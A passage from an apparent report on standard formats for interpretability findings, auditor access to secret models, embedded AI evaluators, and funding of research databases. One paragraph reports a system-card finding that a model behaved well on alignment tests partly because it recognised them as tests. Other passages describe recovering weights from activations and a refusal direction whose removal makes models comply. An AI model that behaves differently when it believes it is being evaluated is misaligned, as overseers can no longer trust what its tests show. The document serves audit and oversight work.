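| Text and token alignment | named sample of 10 million tokens, last token of each shared window |
| Score | 0.74 |
| Next-best candidate | feature 3310, with a score of 0.69 |
| Same effect when ablated | not tested |

The relation field avoids giving one identifier to two regions with different borders. Listing the next-best candidate lets readers see when a match was nearly a tie, as it is here, which could be a sign that the feature has split. Because the match is stored separately, anyone who finds a better method can replace the match without changing the original labels or tests, just as anatomists can redraw a border without warping the brains again.

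## Exchanging findings with auditors when the model is secret

The formats in earlier sections mostly assume that the reader can download the model. If feature 4,127 belonged to a model that a company kept on its own servers, an outsider could not recompute any of the numbers in the feature's address or evidence record, even if both were complete. The company could help by publishing the dictionary or some activations, but those files can reveal parts of the model.

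### What dictionaries and activations give away

The shape of a dictionary reveals the length of the model's vectors, which companies often keep secret. A transcoder reveals more, because it is an approximate copy of one of the model's MLPs.

Activations can even reveal exact weights. A model computes its logits by multiplying its final vector, which has $d$ entries, by a matrix $W$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose a file contains the final vectors and all the logits for $d$ token positions. With the vectors as the columns of $H$ and the logits as the columns of $Z$,

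$$Z = WH, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W = ZH^{-1},$$

provided that no vector is a combination of the others. In a model the size of Llama 3.3 70B, $d$ is 8,192 and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. The activations for one long magazine article would therefore be enough to recover about a billion weights, apart from rounding errors. That is only 1.5% of the model, but anyone with the inputs and outputs of another layer could train a copy of that layer too.

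Outsiders can sometimes recover a model's last weight matrix from its outputs alone. In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered this matrix, up to a linear transformation, for two older OpenAI models, using only the public programming interface and spending less than $20.

Shared findings could also be misused. In several open models, researchers have found a direction that largely controls whether the model refuses harmful requests, and removing it makes the model comply. Publishing such a direction for a secret model would help someone who had stolen the weights, but not ordinary users, who can't edit the model's activations. The thief could probably find the direction anyway. The example texts may be more dangerous, because the passages that most strongly activate a feature related to making pathogens could contain instructions for making one.

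These risks differ a lot between parts of a record. The effect of an ablation is a single number that reveals very little, so a company that keeps the dictionary secret doesn't need to keep the whole record secret.

### What outside evaluators can see

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so METR examines the information and publishes its own assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six people, who use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools.

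Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions under the agreement, while EconoTimes reported that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. So METR can publish a conclusion that Anthropic dislikes, but perhaps without the evidence for it.

OpenAI's arrangements, announced in November, give each of four assessors a narrower task. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for the first three assessors in the table, and Transluce gives its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

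| Assessor | Subject | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions | selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, staff |
| Goodfire | monitoring and debugging of training runs | model internals, through Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | samples from checkpoints, transcripts, monitoring records |
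| Transluce | quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | a handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts |

Only Goodfire's task is explicitly about internals, and OpenAI says that work is primarily for its own researchers. Goodfire will also publish some findings, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's independence is also open to question because, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*, OpenAI had considered buying the company, which Anthropic has backed. Mowshowitz adds that Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down.

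Access to a checkpoint does not necessarily include access to its activations. METR will sample from a checkpoint, which means giving it text and reading what it generates. Transluce will see raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning that a model writes before its answer, but these are also text. Transluce's terms include neither weights nor activations, though its staff can use some of their own tools and ask for more access. Apollo Research's terms include the tools and computing power for independent testing, which might allow work on internals.

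The assessors have criticised the limits. Transluce said its six-week pilot is not comparable to the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) made the same comparison for the whole programme. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo Research's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training".

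The assessors' reports will be prose. Apollo Research plans two, each covering its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess. It can't publish anything based only on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights.

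Transluce will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Evaluators therefore have a standard for describing the conditions of an audit, but not yet one for its findings. A more basic problem, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that companies rarely make structured, standardized safety claims that anyone could verify or falsify. She worries that discussion of auditing has advanced faster than the science.

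### A result from a system card

The public mostly learns about the internals of secret models from system cards, the documents that companies publish about a new model's abilities and safety. One example is the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the model behaved well in alignment tests partly because it recognised them as tests. They looked for sparse autoencoder features that had become more active on such tests during training, and several seemed to represent fake or suspicious situations. When they suppressed representations of this kind, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

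This is a causal test with a comparison, so it is better evidence than a label alone. The table compares the card with the parts of a checkable record.

| Part of the record | Given in the card | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Model | product name | weights |
| Feature | a description in words | the dictionary, without which nobody can look the feature up |
| Inputs | the kinds of test, with examples | the complete set of test runs |
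| Intervention | suppression by steering | the directions themselves |
| Measurement | how often the model misbehaved | the full transcripts behind the rates |
| Comparison | steering with random features | the random features' directions |

A reader can judge whether Anthropic ran a sensible test and can try the same method on an open model. If the method worked there, that would support the method but would not show that the result for Claude was correct.

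### Running the auditor's code beside the model

Auditors could test a model without receiving its weights by using a remote service like NDIF's, which runs experiments on large models. The auditor would send an intervention graph to a server where the model is already loaded. The graph might specify, for example, replacing feature 4,127's activation with its average and measuring the logits. The server would return only the values that the auditor asked to keep. NDIF hosts open models, but a company could run a similar server for a secret one.

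The company would have to limit what the server returns. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 GB, while the effect of an ablation takes up 4 bytes. With a limit of 1 MB for a whole audit, the server could return at most 0.0007% of the weights. But a feature's direction takes up only 16 kB, so a size limit would not protect it, and someone would also have to review what each experiment returns.

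The auditor could then measure a feature's effect on prompts they chose, and even train a dictionary that never leaves the company's server. In their audit guidelines, Lan and colleagues suggest further tests, such as evaluating random examples instead of hand-picked ones and running the method on a model with shuffled weights, where it should fail. Saved experiments would also make an audit repeatable, because a later auditor could send the same graph to the next version of the model if its parts still had the same names. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, considers repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise important alongside access.

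The auditor would still have to trust that the server is running the right model and returning unaltered results. Comparing its answers with those of the public product would catch a crude substitution. Some recent GPUs can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, so the auditor could rely less on the company and more on the chip's manufacturer. The company could also read the auditor's prompts and train later models to do well on them, so the auditor would need new prompts each time.

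### A public summary and a restricted file

METR's work with companies already produces two tiers of records. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participant, the participants approved what it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

The public version may contain little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about the pace of research, not model internals, but it shows how such an agreement can work in practice. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could accelerate other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table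 of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

A summary can also be accurate and still leave readers with the wrong impression. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR used one of the private indicators to calculate a factor of 1.97, which readers of the public version could not have distinguished from 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

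Access to the private version also affected the broader assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A schema could make redactions easier to see by requiring the same fields in both files. The example below uses invented values for the blue feature.

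| Field | Public file | Restricted file |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | pushes the model towards naming blue objects | the same |
| Address | withheld as commercially sensitive | checkpoint, layer, dictionary and feature number |
| Effect of ablation | 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random features | the effect on each of 200 prompts |
| Prompts | 20 chosen at random | all 200 |
| Outside check | auditor's name, date, and what they reran | the auditor's code and results |
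| Does the conclusion depend on withheld fields? | yes, the address | not applicable |

The restricted file could include traces in NDIF's INIF format. An auditor with both files could check that the summary is fair and that the average effect is 0.8. The auditor would have to trust that the restricted file came from the model, unless they could also rerun the experiment, and everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

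Auditors can also assess the redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted version and considered, among other things, how much Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were good.

### What genetics learned from controlled access

Geneticists have worked with two tiers of access since 2007, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) introduced rules for sharing data through dbGaP, its database of genotypes and phenotypes. Anyone can read a study's documents and descriptions of its variables. To get data about individual participants, a researcher must describe the planned project and have an official at their institution sign the request. A committee then checks that the project fits what the participants consented to. This can take weeks, and a project that combines several datasets may need approval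 from several committees.

The delay is a drawback, but much of this data would otherwise not have been shared at all. Paltoo, Rodriguez and colleagues reported in 2014 that dbGaP had given 2,221 investigators access to 304 studies, and that this access had led to 924 publications.

NIH also found it hard to decide what was safe to publish. At first the public tier included summary figures, such as how common each genetic variant was among the patients in a study. In 2008, Homer and colleagues showed that someone who already had a person's genetic profile could use these figures to work out whether that person had taken part. NIH moved the summaries into the restricted tier, then made most of them public again in 2018. AI companies could also publish too much or restrict too much, since few people would have guessed that a model's logits could be used to recover its last matrix.

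The committees that control dbGaP belong to the funder and mainly protect the participants, whereas an AI company that decides on redactions has an interest in how the findings look. Apollo Research's agreement rules out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can take disputes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's complete findings, but the public version can't include results for models that OpenAI uses only internally.

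### Committing to a record in advance

A company could alter a restricted file after learning what an auditor plans to check. A cryptographic commitment makes this detectable. The company joins the record $m$ to a long random number $r$ and publishes the hash

$$c = \mathrm{Hash}(r \,\|\, m).$$

Later the company gives $r$ and $m$ to the auditor, who recomputes the hash. If the company had changed the record, the new hash would not match the original. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, someone who knew everything in a record except which of 80 layers it referred to could hash all 80 versions and see which one matched.

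One published hash can cover many records if the company arranges them in a Merkle tree. The company hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains. To prove that one record was among a million without revealing the others, the company discloses that record, its random number and about 20 other hashes, which take up 640 bytes.

Commitments work well with random checks. Suppose a company commits to 1,000 findings about features, and an auditor picks $n$ of them at random to rerun beside the model. If a fraction $f$ are wrong, the chance of catching at least one is about

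$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

With 60 checks, the auditor has a 95% chance of finding an error if 5% of the findings are wrong, but only a 45% chance if 1% are.

A commitment shows that a record hasn't changed, but the record may have been false from the start. The company could also have left out unfavourable findings before computing the hash. If the company committed to a test plan before running the tests, the auditor could ask for the result of every planned test, which would make such omissions easier to spot.

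The company can commit to the model's weights in the same way, so that auditors in different months can confirm that they tested the same model. Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that a result came from the committed weights without revealing them, so an auditor would not need access to the server. These proofs have been slow for large models. In 2024, the system zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. A proof also would not show that the company's customers were using the same weights.

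### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation must include the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods, the main design choices and the results of evaluations. Providers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, must also describe their evaluation methods and adversarial testing in detail.

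One item on the list, "the relevance of the different parameters", could be stretched to cover findings about internals. But the Act does not require anyone to look for features or circuits, so a company could comply without examining its model's internals. The Act also doesn't set a format for reporting such findings.

The Commission's own powers are broader. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the documentation is not enough. It can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording seems broad enough to include activations, though the article doesn't mention them. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It has to protect trade secrets it obtains this way, so much of the evidence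 would probably stay in a restricted file.

The voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act is more specific, and lists activations and gradients among the things that evaluators of the riskiest models may need to access.

Official standards work has not produced a shared format for findings about a model's internals. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the Act, but the Commission's request to them covers ten topics for high-risk AI systems, such as risk management, cybersecurity and record-keeping, which here means logging what a system does in use. The international bodies ISO and IEC have a technical specification on explainability, TS 6254, which describes aims and approaches but does not define a data format. If the Commission appointed experts to examine a model's internals, they would therefore have to agree with the company on what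 a record of their findings should contain.

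## What standards cost, who pays, and when to fix them

An auditor and a company can agree on a record for one audit, but a standard needs people to maintain its files, terms and software for years. This work was funded in different ways for the three older standards.

| Standard | Main funding | Work that the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology | $9.5 million from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), for a grant that runs from June 2022 to March 2027 | most of the annotation, which member databases pay for |
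| Neurodata Without Borders (NWB) | $5.9 million from NIH, April 2021 to February 2026 | the time laboratories spend converting files |
| Allen atlases | $400 million from Paul Allen, in gifts announced in 2003 and 2012 | the time other laboratories spend registering brains |

These figures cover different kinds of work, and Allen's gifts also paid for a lot of research besides the atlases, so the table doesn't show which standard was cheapest.

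### Grants, gifts and other people's time

The Gene Ontology's central grant pays for the ontology, the coordination of annotations and the software. The total committed by May 2025 was $9,501,474, according to HigherGov's *Gene Ontology Consortium and Knowledgebase*. NIH's *Gene Ontology Consortium and Knowledgebase* lists a yearly award of $2.6 million for fiscal 2022, and NIH's 2024 record of the same grant lists $2.3 million.

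Other budgets pay for most of the annotation. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Annotation contributors* lists about 35 current groups, many with their own funders. NIH funds the yeast, worm, zebrafish and mouse databases through separate grants. The Wellcome Trust funds PomBase, and subscriptions fund the database for the plant *Arabidopsis*. One group runs a competition in which teams of undergraduates annotate genes. According to NIH's *Alliance Central*, NIH also spent $5.2 million in fiscal 2024 on software that seven of the animal and yeast databases share with the Gene Ontology. That is more than twice the central grant for the same year, though the software has many other uses.

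Aleksander and colleagues report that curators took new experimental annotations from roughly 15,000 papers in three years. Karp (2016), in *How much does curation cost?*, calculated that curating an article for another database, EcoCyc, which covers one bacterium, cost $219. As a rough estimate, 15,000 papers at that rate would cost about $3.3 million, or $1.1 million a year. Karp put the cost of curation at 0.088% of the cost of the research behind the article. He runs EcoCyc and was responding to NIH officials' worries about the expense, so he had a reason to find a favourable comparison. But even if the true share were ten times higher, it would be under 1%.

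Neurodata Without Borders (NWB) has relied on a series of grants. According to its *Neuro Open Source Software*, the Kavli Foundation has supported NWB since 2014 and paid for the beta of version 2.0. NIH then gave Berkeley Lab and the Allen Institute $2 million to continue the redesign. The largest grant, for spreading and maintaining the format, was $5,871,405 over nearly five years, according to HigherGov's *Advancing Standardization of Neurophysiology Data through Dissemination of NWB*. NWB's *Grants and Projects* also lists money from the Simons Foundation for the MATLAB library and seed grants from Kavli that helped laboratories convert their data.

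Those seed grants covered only part of the conversion work. According to the summary of the largest grant, "a substantial energy barrier remains for labs to standardize their data". If 50 laboratories each needed a programmer for two months, for example, the total would be more than eight years of work, and hardly any of it would appear in NWB's accounts. A smaller NIH project lets recording software write NWB files directly. The project's description, OpenGrants' *AqNWB*, calls the usual practice of converting files afterwards "inefficient and error-prone". Gillon and colleagues similarly argue that researchers would have much less to do if manufacturers standardised the output of commercial recording equipment.

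The Allen Institute had a much simpler source of money, a wealthy donor of the kind few fields can count on. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, started it in 2003 with $100 million and committed another $300 million in 2012. The institute could hire its own staff and collect its own data, so it didn't have to persuade dozens of laboratories to contribute before the mouse atlas was useful.

### The US cuts of 2025 and 2026

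In May 2025 NIH terminated all its grants to Harvard University, including the one for FlyBase, the fruit fly database that helped found the Gene Ontology. NIH had funded FlyBase through Harvard since 1992, according to The Transmitter's *Fly database secures funding for another year but future remains in flux*. In a letter to its users, FlyBase put the loss at more than $2 million a year, about as much as the Gene Ontology's central grant. Harvard paid its eight FlyBase employees for a few months but refused an extension, and all eight lost their jobs. The teams in Indiana and Cambridge, UK, continued with reserves, donations and emergency money from the Wellcome Trust. By October, FlyBase had raised enough to operate for another year (FlyBase, 2025).

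NIH later restored the money for the American teams but not the share that had paid curators in Cambridge, England. In March, FlyBase (2026) asked fly laboratories for annual contributions and warned that without them the database would "become frozen in its current state". It still published a new release in June. The harm to Gene Ontology users would mostly be gradual, because the existing fly annotations would remain available but curators would take longer to get to new papers. The UK Medical Research Council also supports FlyBase, which may soften the effect.

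NWB's largest grant ran its full term and ended on 28 February 2026. Before then, The Transmitter's *Neurophysiology data-sharing system faces funding cliff* reported that the team had found no replacement. Congress had already cut the base funding of the NIH programme behind the grant by more than half in fiscal 2023. Oliver Rübel, who led the grant with Ben Dichter, compared NWB to a road that stays usable for a while even though nobody is filling the potholes. DANDI, the archive that depends on the NWB format, has an NIH grant until April 2029, so its funding may be more secure than NWB's.

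Many other databases face the same risk. The Global Biodata Coalition's *Safeguarding Global Biodata Resources in a Challenging Funding Landscape* reports that 32 of the 52 resources it considers essential to biology receive US federal money, and estimates that this money is the primary or critical source of funding for 26 of them. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *About the Gene Ontology* lists the Gene Ontology as one of the 52. The Gene Ontology continued to publish releases in 2026, but its central grant ends on 31 March 2027.

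NIH's overall budget is a poor guide to what happens to a particular database. Foster reports in *The NIH funding crisis that could reshape biotech for years to come* that the budget survived a proposed 40% cut, but the number of grants is falling. In *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show*, Kim (2026) likewise describes deeper disruption that the fairly steady total doesn't show.

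Scientific databases often disappeared in calmer times too. *Sustainable funding for biocuration* cites a survey in which 62.3% of 326 databases listed in 1997 were dead 18 years later. The survivors tended to have long-term support from an institution or directly from a government, while the rest tended to depend on short grants. For *Sustainability during instability*, Imker (2025) interviewed the people behind nine long-lived databases, who expected closure to mean losing expertise as well as access to data.

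### Who maintains the interpretability tools

Neuronpedia began with a three-month grant and has depended on short grants since. Its creator, Johnny Lin, also used personal money to help keep the site running. In 2025 Lin thanked the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and AISTOF, all of which support work on AI safety. Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia and the dictionary library SAELens, also takes public donations through a fiscal host, Ashgro.

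The site is also short of engineering time. Lin wrote that research collaborations "don't scale well" because each one needs work from Neuronpedia's own engineers. To prepare the code for public release, the team put most major changes on hold for about two months. The release makes the site less fragile because anyone can now copy the code and more than 4 TB of data and run a separate version. But they would have to pay for servers and learn how the code works, and Lin expected Neuronpedia's team to keep doing most of the work on collaborations in the near term.

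Other tools depend on each other in ways that are easy to overlook. Murano, for example, needs nnterp, NNsight and Hugging Face's Transformers library. If nobody had been maintaining nnterp when Transformers changed the output of its layers, tools built on nnterp might have returned wrong numbers without warning.

Researchers who maintain such tools get little credit for it. Ghosh (2025), in *An Intelligent Infrastructure as a Foundation for Modern Science*, describes the same problem in neuroscience, where careers depend on publications and well-documented software is given lower priority. This is one reason to prefer plain formats such as JSON for records. If a library's maintainers leave, other people can still open the files and read the field names.

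### Checking a million labels

Suppose that a public database wanted people to check 1 million feature labels and that each check took 5 minutes. The total would be

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times 5}{60} \approx 83{,}000 \text{ hours},$$

or about 42 working years of 2,000 hours. At an assumed $50 an hour, it would cost $4.2 million, nearly twice the Gene Ontology's central grant for 2024.

Five minutes is realistic for simple material. *A CTD–Pfizer collaboration* describes five curators reviewing 88,000 articles about drugs, diseases and symptoms. In a pilot, they needed 4.2 minutes per article, compared with about 20 minutes for the more complicated articles their database usually covers. The time needed to check a label would vary in the same way. Checking "the word blue" might take a minute, while a feature with no obvious theme could take half an hour.

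Volunteers are unlikely to do all of this. *Crowd-sourcing and author submission as alternatives to professional curation* describes a genome database that built a tool for outside scientists to add annotations but received few. Neuronpedia's game did much better, with more than 10,000 labels, but that is only about 1% of a million.

A language model could reduce the checking people have to do by scoring every label and passing them only the doubtful ones. If it flagged 5%, they would have 50,000 labels to check, about two years of work for one person. They should also check a random sample of the labels that passed. A sample of 2,000 would take 167 hours and give the error rate to within about two percentage points, but it would not show which of the remaining 948,000 labels were wrong.

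Biologists have found that software can save curators time even when it is not very accurate. *Can we replace curation with information extraction software?* describes a program that suggested where in the cell a protein is found, and a curator then approved or corrected the suggestion. The program made curators 2.5 times as fast at one database and ten times as fast at another, although its accuracy scores were only 0.51 and 0.55 out of 1. Current models are far better at reading than that program, which is more than ten years old. Even so, Aleksander and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that programs predicting a protein's function from its sequence were not yet precise enough for the Gene Ontology to include their results.

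Unlike those programs, an automated checker for features can run the experiment itself. It can search for new texts that should activate a feature, ablate the feature and measure the effect, without a laboratory. People would still have to decide what a term means and how large an effect must be to count. They would also have to test the checker, especially if it uses the same language model that wrote the labels. A model that missed coffins when labelling the coffee feature may miss them again when checking it.

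### Why people adopt a standard

Sometimes an archive or a journal requires researchers to use a standard. DANDI's preference for NWB, together with NIH's rules on sharing data, gives neuroscientists a reason to convert their files. Such requirements are better at getting data deposited than at changing how people work. Ghosh, who leads DANDI, writes that adoption of NWB and similar standards is still inconsistent even though public archives promote them. Ashley Juavinett, who wrote a textbook on using NWB data, told The Transmitter that much of the early effort had gone into getting data into the format, while use of the data had lagged. Journals that required MIAME also had trouble with adoption, and many authors didn't deposit their data.

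Useful tools are a stronger incentive, as enrichment analysis has been for the Gene Ontology. But enrichment analysis rewards people for using annotations, not for writing them, so somebody still has to pay the curators. An interpretability tool would ideally reward both. For example, a library could write a complete record whenever someone runs an ablation, then use that record to draw the plots the researcher wanted anyway.

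A standard can also spread because one organisation produces most of the data. The Allen Institute mapped about 20,000 genes and built the template for its maps, so laboratories that wanted to compare their results with its data had good reason to use its coordinates. Neuronpedia similarly based its schema for attribution graphs on Anthropic's files. A standard can spread quickly this way, but everyone else inherits the producer's choices, such as where the Allen Institute draws the border between motor and sensory cortex.

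### Fixing formats now or waiting

Without a shared standard, the number of converters a field needs grows faster than the number of formats. If a field has $n$ formats, converting directly between every pair takes $n(n-1)$ converters, because each pair needs one in each direction. If each format is instead converted to and from a common format, the field needs only $2n$. Ten formats would therefore need 90 converters without a standard and 20 with one.

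Automated research makes it harder to adopt a standard late. At about 5 cents each, a program could annotate a million heavily pruned attribution graphs for $50,000. If the files don't identify the dictionary or the program that wrote the labels, nobody is likely to add this information to a million of them later. People also become attached to the way they already work. Gillon and colleagues expect adoption to be much harder for established laboratories than for new ones, which can build a standard into their work from the beginning.

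The argument for waiting is that researchers keep changing what they study. Neuronpedia started with neurons in 2023 and soon added features from sparse autoencoders. Transcoders and attribution graphs followed in 2025, and sparse attention features and dictionaries shared by several models appeared in 2026. Lin recalled that before the public release, Neuronpedia's database schema was "changing significantly from week to week". A detailed standard from 2023 would have had no place for most of these kinds of data. But old kinds of data can become useful again. Neuronpedia has recently added millions of neurons, and some circuit researchers have returned to them.

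The older standards give some support to both arguments. The short life of NWB 1.0 is weak evidence against haste, because waiting would not have corrected its narrow scope or its unreliable software. MAGE-ML, which needed a simpler replacement within four years, is a clearer case of specifying too much.

The Gene Ontology's founders started early with loose definitions, and their successors are still fixing the resulting problems. But if the founders had waited for the vocabulary to settle, biologists would have gone without more than 20 years of shared annotations. Stable identifiers let the founders start early, just as keeping region borders separate from measurements let the Allen Institute revise its atlas.

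The choice of what to standardize now should depend on which parts of a record would be impossible to recover later. If the record of the blue feature identifies the exact model, dictionary and text, a program can recompute its activations, write a new label and repeat the ablation in whatever format people prefer in 2030. If the record omits the dictionary's version, it may never be possible to identify feature 4,127 again. The case for standardizing the identifying fields now is therefore much stronger than the case for standardizing the layout of everything else.

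### A small core with extensions

One compromise is a small core that rarely changes, with separate extensions for newer kinds of data. The core below is an illustration.

| Core field | Reason to fix it early |
|---|---|
| Format version, and the name and version of each extension | a program can tell which parts it is unable to read |
| Model commit and weight processing | nobody can reliably infer them from the results |
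| Kind of part, and its full address | neurons, attention heads and dictionary features can appear in the same database |
| Exact tokens | the same text can be split in several ways |
| Person or program that made the claim, and the date | users can remove the output of a faulty program |
| Links to evidence | new tests can sit beside old ones |

An extension for attribution graphs could then define nodes and links, and another could add the pairs of features that jointly cause a model to attend to a position. A program that supported only the core could still find every claim about a given model. It would also detect that it was missing information, which a program that reads Neuronpedia's current graph files can't do.

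NWB's extensions show that this arrangement can work, but also that it takes effort to maintain. If the core leaves too much to extensions, users complain that the format is not restrictive enough, and two groups can write incompatible extensions for the same thing. Someone then has to compare them, choose one and update the software. NWB's largest grant paid for work of this kind, such as adding support for new methods of measuring brain activity with light and of tracking an animal's posture.

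A shared standard for interpretability could probably be maintained with less funding than the $1.2 million a year that NWB received, since the field has fewer source formats. It would still need a few people employed for longer than a typical grant lasts. They could limit their workload by admitting an extension to the core only after two groups that did not write it have used it to exchange files and reproduce each other's numbers.
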